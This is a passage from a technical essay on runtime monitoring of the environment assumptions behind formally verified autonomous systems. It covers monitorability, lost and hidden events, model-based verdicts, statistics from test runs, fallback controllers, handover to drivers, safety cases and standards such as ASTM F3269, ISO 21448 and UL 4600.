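| The driver accelerates before the car reaches the limit | yes, once the driver accelerates | yes |
| The driver accelerates only when it is safe | no | yes |
| The mast opens at some point | yes, once it opens | no |
| Whenever the driver presses the accelerator, a release eventually follows | no | no |

The third rule is a co-safety property, meaning that every run that satisfies it does so after finitely many events. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) states that a monitor can report only the violation of a safety property and only the satisfaction of a co-safety property. The first rule is an exception because it is a safety property that nothing can violate after the driver has accelerated.

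The monitor cannot raise an alarm for the third or fourth rule, so the absence of one is no evidence that either rule holds. Adding a deadline to each rule would make an alarm possible.

A monitor can also lose the ability to reach a verdict during a run. Suppose a specification joins the first and fourth rules with "and". Until the driver accelerates, the monitor can still report that the car reached the limit too early. After that, the first rule can't fail and the fourth can't produce a verdict, so the monitor will never reach one. Bauer and colleagues call such a trace an ugly prefix.

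Researchers usually discard properties with this defect as non-monitorable. In *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) study how a monitor can still verify them in part. In the example, the monitor would catch a violation of the first rule. An engineer would need to know when the monitor could no longer raise an alarm, because a log without alarms looks the same before and after that point.

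Finer verdicts can help here. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a four-valued version of temporal logic that splits "inconclusive" into two provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false". A safety property that has not failed yet is presumably true, and a co-safety property that has not succeeded yet is presumably false. A closed mast would then get "presumably false" rather than the same verdict as a careful driver.

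### Lost and hidden events

Sánchez and colleagues point out that most research on monitoring distributed systems assumes that computers don't crash and that the network doesn't corrupt, lose, duplicate or reorder messages. In the cruise control, a single lost message can hide a violation. If the network loses `−safe`, the monitor still treats the road as safe and accepts the driver's next press of the accelerator.

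A change in the order of events can have the same effect. Suppose the road becomes unsafe while the driver is accelerating, and the driver releases the pedal a second later. The monitor should reject `−safe`, but if the release reaches it first, the monitor accepts both events. Other losses cause false alarms. If `+safe` never arrives, the monitor rejects the driver's acceleration even though the road is safe.

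A monitor that has stopped also raises no alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that engineers specify how a monitor behaves when it fails, for instance because a service is interrupted or its information is out of date. A simple precaution is to make the monitor send a regular signal while it is working.

Some events never reach the monitor because no sensor can detect them. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, analyses what an observer can infer about such an event from the rest of the trace. He describes four small systems that send a normal signal at every step unless a hidden error occurs. In each case, suppose the observer has received only normal signals so far:

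| Effect of the hidden error | What the normal signals show |
|---|---|
| The signal is blank at the step where the error occurs | There has been no error |
| A permanent warning starts two steps later | There was no error up to two steps ago |
| A permanent warning starts after a delay of any length | An error may have occurred at any time |
| None | An error may have occurred at any time |

The first three systems are diagnosable, meaning that after every error the observer eventually knows that it happened. With K for "the observer knows that" and P for "at some point up to now", the condition is:

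□(error → ◇K P error)

Before building the monitor, engineers can use a model checker to test this condition on a model of the system and find out whether their sensors are sufficient. But a diagnosable system may still have no limit on the detection delay, as in the third row, so they should also check that the delay stays within a fixed number of steps.

A monitor that can't distinguish all the events can still report this limitation. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) uses six verdicts. One means that the monitor can never report a violation, although it may still report that the property is satisfied or undefined. An engineer who received this verdict would know not to rely on the absence of alarms.

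Zheng and colleagues include this problem in their research agenda. To generate a monitor from a verified property, engineers would have to identify which variables and events the monitor can observe, what history it must keep, how it represents uncertainty, and under what conditions it can soundly detect a violation.

### Adding a model of the system

A monitor can infer hidden events if it has a model of the system that produces the trace. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta's *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* uses the example of a water heater. While the heater is running, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 per step until it reaches 100. While the heater is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 per step until it reaches 0. A fault turns the heater off permanently. The monitor observes the temperature and the command to switch on, but not whether the heater is running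 or broken.

The property is that whenever someone switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100. An ordinary monitor can never give a verdict on this, for the same reason as in the example of the driver who must eventually release the accelerator.

Suppose the command to switch on arrives when the temperature is 0, and the next two readings are 20 and 10. The rise shows that the heater was running, and the fall shows that it stopped. In the model, only a fault can stop a running heater, and the fault is permanent. The water will therefore never reach 100, and the monitor reports a violation at the third reading.

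The model also lets the monitor warn earlier. Suppose the water has to reach 100 within seven steps. If it is still below 40 after four, the monitor can already report a violation, because the water can heat by at most 60 in the remaining three steps.

To choose a verdict, the monitor considers every complete run of the model that fits the observations so far:

| Runs of the model that fit | Verdict |
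|---|---|
| None | out of model |
| Some, and all satisfy the property | conditionally true |
| Some, and all violate the property | conditionally false |
| Some that satisfy it and some that violate it | inconclusive |

In the simplest version, after each reading, a model checker tries to prove that every run of the model that fits the readings so far satisfies the property, and also that every such run violates it. It can prove both only if no run fits, in which case the trace is out of model. For instance, no run would fit if the temperature jumped from 20 to 50 in one step.

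Repeating the two proofs as the trace grows would soon become too slow, so Cimatti and colleagues store a formula for the set of states the system might be in and update it after each reading. With further shortcuts, they need the full model checker at most twice in a run. In the worst case, however, the formula can grow without limit.

The word "conditionally" matters because the model may be wrong. Suppose the heater works but someone pours cold water into the tank, and the temperature falls from 20 to 10. The model doesn't account for added cold water, but a heater fault would explain the same readings, so the monitor reports "conditionally false". At the next step, the heater raises the temperature to 25, which a broken heater could not do, so the verdict changes to "out of model". For one step, the monitor was wrong about the heater and did not report that its model had failed.

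These verdicts also give a precise meaning to the absence of an alarm from a monitor of verification assumptions. Suppose the model includes both the verified agent and its environment, and the model checker has proved the property. Every run of the model then satisfies the property, so the verdict is "conditionally true" from the first event. The verdict stays the same until the trace is out of model, which is when Ferrando and colleagues' monitor would raise its alarm.

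### From clean tests to future operation

Engineers also want to use silent test runs to predict how often the assumptions will fail in service. Suppose each run has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

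The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 runs without an alarm, the upper limit is 0.3%. To reach a limit of one in a million, engineers would need about three million such runs. At half an hour per run, one car would have to drive nonstop for about 170 years.

The 0.3% limit means that if the true rate were higher, a series of 1,000 silent runs would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. A rate of 0.3% may still be too high for a large fleet, since it would allow 30 violations a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 daily drives.

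This calculation covers only violations that the monitor detects. If the monitor detects half of all violations, the limit on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose 20 test drivers complete 50 runs each. If some people habitually keep a foot on the accelerator and others never do, further runs with the same driver add very little information. In the extreme case, the test contains 20 independent observations instead of 1,000, and the upper limit on the share of drivers with this habit is about 14%.

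The tests must also be representative, meaning that conditions occur as often in them as they will in service. Testing in summer provides little evidence about icy roads, and simulated drivers do only what they are programmed to do. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that testing examines preselected scenarios and that covering every scenario is infeasible. A monitor doesn't solve this problem, because it checks the situations that occur but doesn't choose them.

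Independence and representativeness are therefore also assumptions about the environment. Engineers can look for evidence against them, such as by comparing the weather in the tests and in service, but runs without an alarm can't confirm them. Drivers may also change their behaviour after the tests. For example, they might use the accelerator less carefully once they learn that the car brakes by itself.

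Revising the model also weakens the evidence from earlier runs. Suppose a violation occurs in run 900 of 1,000, and the engineers change a constraint to allow it. All 1,000 logs may now pass, but the engineers chose the new constraint partly to make the first 900 pass. Only the last 100 runs test it independently, so the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3%, not 0.3%.

### Violations that do no harm

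An alarm doesn't always mean danger, since a driver may press both pedals without causing a crash. In 2018, Ferrando and colleagues called distinguishing dangerous violations from acceptable ones a significant issue, but left it for later work.

Engineers could sort many violations in advance by removing each constraint in turn and running the model checker again. If the property still holds, violating that constraint alone can't make it fail. For the original cruise control, this would classify pressing both pedals as harmless, at least for the one property Ferrando and colleagues checked.

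However, two violations that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose a rover tips over only if it moves its mast while driving on a slope. One constraint excludes slopes and another excludes moving the mast while driving. The rover stays upright if either constraint holds, so the model checker would classify each as unnecessary. It would find the danger only if engineers removed both at once. With nine constraints, there are 512 combinations to check, and the checks with the fewest constraints may run out of memory.

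A second approach is to monitor a weaker assumption, such as the one Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate or the safe region Mitsch and Platzer take from the proof. This avoids alarms about behaviour that the proof did not need to rule out.

The monitor could also report the size of a violation. Schirmer distinguishes qualitative verdicts (whether a property holds) from quantitative ones (by how much). A quantitative verdict would differ between a driver who accelerates when the gap is 1 metre too short and one who accelerates when it is 40 metres too short. Some temporal logics instead distinguish a rule that fails briefly from one that fails permanently. This is less useful for the cruise control, because even a brief press of the accelerator can cause a crash.

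Unnecessary alarms take up working time because an engineer has to investigate each one. If they trigger an intervention, they also interrupt useful work. When Wang and colleagues used the strictest threshold for stopping a household agent, the agent lost most of its useful work, although some of the stops prevented unsafe behaviour.

Even a low rate of unnecessary alarms can be a problem when real danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous violation occurs once in 100,000 drives and the monitor always detects it, but the monitor also raises an unnecessary alarm once in 1,000 drives. About 100 of every 101 alarms would then be unnecessary. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as one way monitoring fails. A driver who has dismissed a hundred unnecessary alarms may well dismiss a real one. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to reduce the unnecessary ones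 to one in 100,000 drives without missing any dangerous violations.

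## What should a deployed system do when an assumption fails?

During testing, engineers can respond to a violation by revising the environment model and verifying the agent again. This takes too long when the car is already driving on a public road. The unstructured cruise-control check of 2021 took about 12 minutes, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers almost 22 kilometres in that time. Before running the check again, someone would have to find the cause of the violation and rewrite the constraint, and the new proof might fail.

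Even an instant proof might not help, because the model checker starts from the agent's initial state, and the car may be in a state the original search never reached. Engineers therefore have to choose a response before deployment and verify that it works from the states in which the monitor will trigger it.

### Fallback controllers

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when a monitor tells it to. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe, and T the longest time it might need to take control. In state x, the complex controller may continue only if

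Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Reach(x, T) contains every state the system could reach within time T, whatever the complex controller commands. The switch therefore happens while the system is still safe.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out a similar design, called run-time assurance, for aircraft with functions that are hard to certify, such as neural networks. A monitor activates a recovery function when the aircraft crosses an inner limit. The aircraft may then return to normal and give control back to the original function, or remain safely between the inner limit and an outer one under the recovery function. The outer limit marks the edge of acceptable behaviour, so the protection has failed if the aircraft crosses it.

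Designers also have to calculate where the protection works. If Fᵢ is the set of operating points at which recovery function i can keep the aircraft safe, and Mⱼ the set at which monitor j can detect misbehaviour, then

Coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

They do this calculation at design time, so it has its own assumptions. A broken assumption can disable the fallback as well as the main controller. The braking car's fallback, for example, relied on brakes that achieve 5 m/s², but on the wet road they achieved only 3 m/s². Mitsch and Platzer's recoverability theorems have the same limit, since they cover a rejected command but not cases where the physical system already behaves differently from the model.

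The remedy is to verify the fallback under weaker assumptions, which makes it intervene earlier. At 20 m/s, the car needed 54.35 metres of clear road before its monitor would allow another half-second of acceleration. If engineers assume braking of only 3 m/s², it needs 83.75 metres. The fallback then works on the wet road, but on a dry road it takes over almost 30 metres sooner than necessary.

Delays have a similar effect. ASTM requires designers to account for the time it takes to detect the problem, select and start a recovery function, switch to it and complete the recovery. On the dry road, an extra 0.3 seconds before braking starts would add about 9 metres to the 54.35 metres.

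This is the only response described here that ASTM reports as being in service. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. ASTM uses the system as an example and does not report how often it succeeds or intervenes unnecessarily.

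### Stopping

Many fallback controllers stop the vehicle. ISO (2022), in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces the risk when a vehicle can't complete its trip. The definition doesn't require the state to be safe. Stopping in a motorway lane keeps a car from running into anything, but a lorry could still hit it. The delivery robot's proof of passive safety likewise allowed obstacles to hit the robot after it stopped.

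Stopping is the wrong response for some systems. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022) simulates a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. If the radiation reading reaches 250 units, the rover has to abandon its task and drive to the entrance for decontamination. If it stopped instead, it would keep absorbing radiation. A drone can't stay in mid-air without power, but it may be able to land or open a parachute.

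Engineers therefore have to verify that the vehicle can reach the stopping place and that the place is acceptable. Reaching the place requires working brakes, steering and sensors, which the violation may have affected. The second condition is another assumption about the environment. A hard shoulder may be closed for roadworks, and a tunnel may not have one. If no acceptable place is within reach, the vehicle has to keep moving in a reduced mode of operation.

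### Handing over to a person

At level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation, the system drives and a "fallback-ready user" takes over when it can't continue. ISO defines this user as someone who can operate the vehicle and intervene within a time appropriate to the other activities they are allowed to do. At levels 4 and 5, the system must provide the fallback itself.

In the wet-road example, the monitor raised its alarm 2.4 seconds before the impact. A driver who was reading would have to look up, understand the situation and act in that time. The car was already braking as hard as it could, so the driver would have to steer around the obstacle.

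Handing control to the driver can't replace an automatic fallback. A proof of the handover has to show that the car stays safe for as long as the driver may need to respond, and that it has another fallback if the driver never does. If drivers may take ten seconds, the car needs a controller that is safe for those ten seconds without relying on the assumption that has just failed.

The car might use a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, but the camera can fail too. ISO gives an example in which the car follows a wrong path because of a sensing problem, the driver is inattentive, and other conditions prevent the camera from detecting the inattention. Engineers who multiply the probabilities of these events need evidence that the events are independent. Low sun, for instance, could affect both the road sensors and the camera.

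ASTM allows a human to be the recovery function, but it defines a recovery function as "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that it meets the required level of rigour. In the F-16 example, however, the pilot is the *unassured* function, because pilots are occasionally disoriented or incapacitated, and a licence doesn't fully address human failure. A designer who relies on a person for recovery needs evidence about that person in that situation.

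UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), covers whether the vehicle correctly performs its part in a change of control, but a driver's vigilance and ability to take over are outside its scope.

### Reduced operation

Engineers can also prepare several proofs, each with weaker assumptions and tighter limits on what the system may do. On the wet road, a car limited to about 15.6 m/s can stop within the distance it needed at 20 m/s on a dry road. When the monitor reports weak braking, the car could switch to this lower limit and keep driving.

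The transition to the slower mode needs its own proof, because the proof for that mode doesn't cover the time spent slowing down. Slowing from 20 to 15.6 m/s at 3 m/s² takes about 1.5 seconds and 26 metres.

Switching between two verified agents has a less obvious problem. Ferrando and colleagues' modified cruise control satisfies its property only if the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe, while the original agent needs no such assumption. A car could therefore run the modified agent and change to the original when the monitor reports an unsafe acceleration. But the original agent brakes only when it loses the belief `safe`. If it starts after that belief has disappeared, nothing prompts it to brake, and its verified property doesn't apply. The engineers would have to add a plan for starting in an unsafe situation and verify the agent from there. (This is a constructed example, which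 Ferrando and colleagues did not test.)

Reduced operation works only if one of the prepared proofs fits the situation and the monitor identifies which assumption has failed. If the monitor mistakes a slippery road for a faulty speed sensor, it may select a mode whose assumptions are also false.

### Reasoning during the run

A system can prepare fewer modes if it can calculate a safe response when it needs one. The patrolling aircraft searched for a new path when its monitor predicted a miss. The calculation has to finish while the current behaviour is still safe, so it usually covers the next few seconds instead of every possible future. A stationary rover has more time, so the 51 seconds that AJPF's structured check of the rover took might be acceptable.

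ASTM allows limits that the system recalculates in flight, but warns that they may be imprecise and need a safety margin. The designer has to verify the program that calculates them, set a time limit for it, and provide a fallback for when it finds no answer. A more basic problem is that the program relies on a model. If the violation showed that the model was wrong, a faster calculation with the same model will produce another unreliable answer.

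### From an alarm to a claim in the safety case

Whether the manufacturer should keep the vehicle in service after any of these responses depends on the vehicle's safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A formal proof can be part of this evidence, and its assumptions then become part of the argument. The University of York's guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation*, recommends monitoring any assumption that safety depends on and that may become false in operation, such as the minimum light level for a visual sensor.

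*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) turns this advice into a procedure. For each claim and piece of evidence in the safety case, engineers ask what could defeat it in operation. They record each answer as a counter-claim, together with the evidence that would show it to be true. For each item of this counter-evidence, they define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and a trigger.

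Their worked example is the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. The top claim is that this component meets a safety requirement, SR1. Two further claims support it: that tests show the component meets SR1, and that its design and development ensure it can. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine items of counter-evidence, including these:

| Claim at risk | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
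| The component meets SR1 | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the test distribution |
| The test platform represents the real car | Changes to sensors or processors | Notice of a modification |
| The design contains no hazardous errors | Software errors found in operation | Notice of an error in object detection |
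| The development process was sound | Software version | The car runs a version nobody has approved |

Some of these monitors are programs, and others are office procedures for collecting reports. In both cases, each alarm is linked directly to a claim. If a garage replaces a camera with a different model, the claim about the test platform no longer holds, and the test results that depend on it are no longer supported. The review of the design may still be valid.

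An alarm about missed pedestrians needs more investigation. The tests may have been poor, the cars may be operating somewhere unexpected, or the trigger may be wrong. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. The manufacturer then has to rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. It might rebut the evidence by showing that other sensors detected the pedestrians the component missed. If it acts, it could limit the cars' speed, keep them out of certain environments or ground the fleet, and it updates the safety case to match.

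The 10% trigger leaves time for this, because the component performed much better in testing than SR1 requires. But 1,000 miles is a short distance for comparing miss rates. Suppose the tests produced 10 misses per 1,000 miles. If misses are independent, an unchanged component would still produce 12 or more in about 30% of 1,000-mile stretches. Over a million miles of fleet driving, an excess of 10% would almost never be due to chance. The manufacturer also needs a way to find out about pedestrians the component missed, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do not specify.

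The same procedure works for a model-checking result. In a safety case for the modified cruise control, the claim that the car keeps returning to a safe or braking state would depend on AJPF's proof and on the assumption about the driver. Any report of an unsafe acceleration defeats the assumption and removes the proof's support for the claim. The same report would not affect the claim for the original agent.

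Cardoso and colleagues start from a tree of failures instead of a safety case. The root is an undesired event, such as radiation damage to the rover, and the branches show how attacks or faults could cause it. Engineers attach an observable event to each node below the root and translate the branches into monitors, so they can trace an alarm to a particular branch. The paper covers detection and explicitly leaves out what the system should do next.

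Both methods depend on engineers anticipating the problem. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend regular reviews of the safety case to add monitors that the first analysis missed. They have demonstrated their procedure only on simplified examples, and plan to evaluate it through case studies by independent engineers and observation in operation.

### Monitors for autonomous aircraft

Schirmer derives monitoring requirements from aviation practice. Standards for crewed aircraft divide a design into item, system and aircraft levels. Schirmer adds mission and operation levels because the safety argument for an autonomous system increasingly depends on the limits placed on its mission and operation.

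| Level | Example of a monitored rule |
|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner produces at least one valid measurement every second |
| System | Acceleration readings over one second match the change in velocity |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | The aircraft visits A, then B, on the way to G |
| Operation | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds |

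The response depends partly on the level at which the assumption fails. If a scanner stops sending data, the system may only need to switch to another sensor, while violations at the operation level often trigger emergency procedures. The rule about climbing also checks the environment, since a strong downdraught could cause a violation of it even if every component worked.

A separate device can enforce such rules. Schirmer describes NASA's Safeguard, an independent unit that can end a drone's flight if it leaves its permitted area, and whose algorithms and code NASA has formally verified. Schirmer argues that handwritten code becomes harder to verify as the trigger conditions grow more complex, and instead generates monitors from a formal specification. In real flight tests, Schirmer found these monitors effective at safeguarding both drone operations and machine-learning components. Flight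 tests are stronger evidence than a simulation, but these tests don't show how often a fleet would need the monitors.

### What the standards require

ASTM approved F3269-21 in July 2021 and published it that November. ASTM lists it as active, and the JSA contents list for ASTM's 2026 volume still includes it. The standard requires the monitor to continuously evaluate the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and to detect signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state. It only recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against rapid switching back and forth.

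These rules concern behaviour rather than the assumptions behind a proof, but two others come closer to addressing assumptions. One requires designers to ensure that the aircraft uses the protection only within its calculated coverage. The other requires the system to check all incoming data for consistency, using known models of how the measured quantities behave together. This second rule resembles a ModelPlex check, but its purpose is to find bad data.

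**ISO 21448:2022** concerns hazards that arise even though no component is faulty, such as when a camera misreads a sign. The first edition dates from June 2022, and ISO now marks it for revision. Clause 13, which was not in the 2019 version, covers the period after users receive the function. Its headings include topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. The standard's introduction gives field monitoring of incidents as an example, which means learning from events after they happen.

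The third edition of UL 4600 appeared in March 2023. UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause of the first edition came with prompts graded from mandatory to recommended. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), which predates the third edition, cites chapter 16 of the standard, which defines SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety. SPIs include collisions and early warning signs, such as pedestrians missed by one sensor. The 2021 article criticises the definition as so general that people may apply it to metrics unrelated to safety.

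None of these provisions calls for a monitor generated from the environment model of a formal proof. A manufacturer could still use one to meet them, for example by reporting assumption violations per 1,000 miles as a safety performance indicator.
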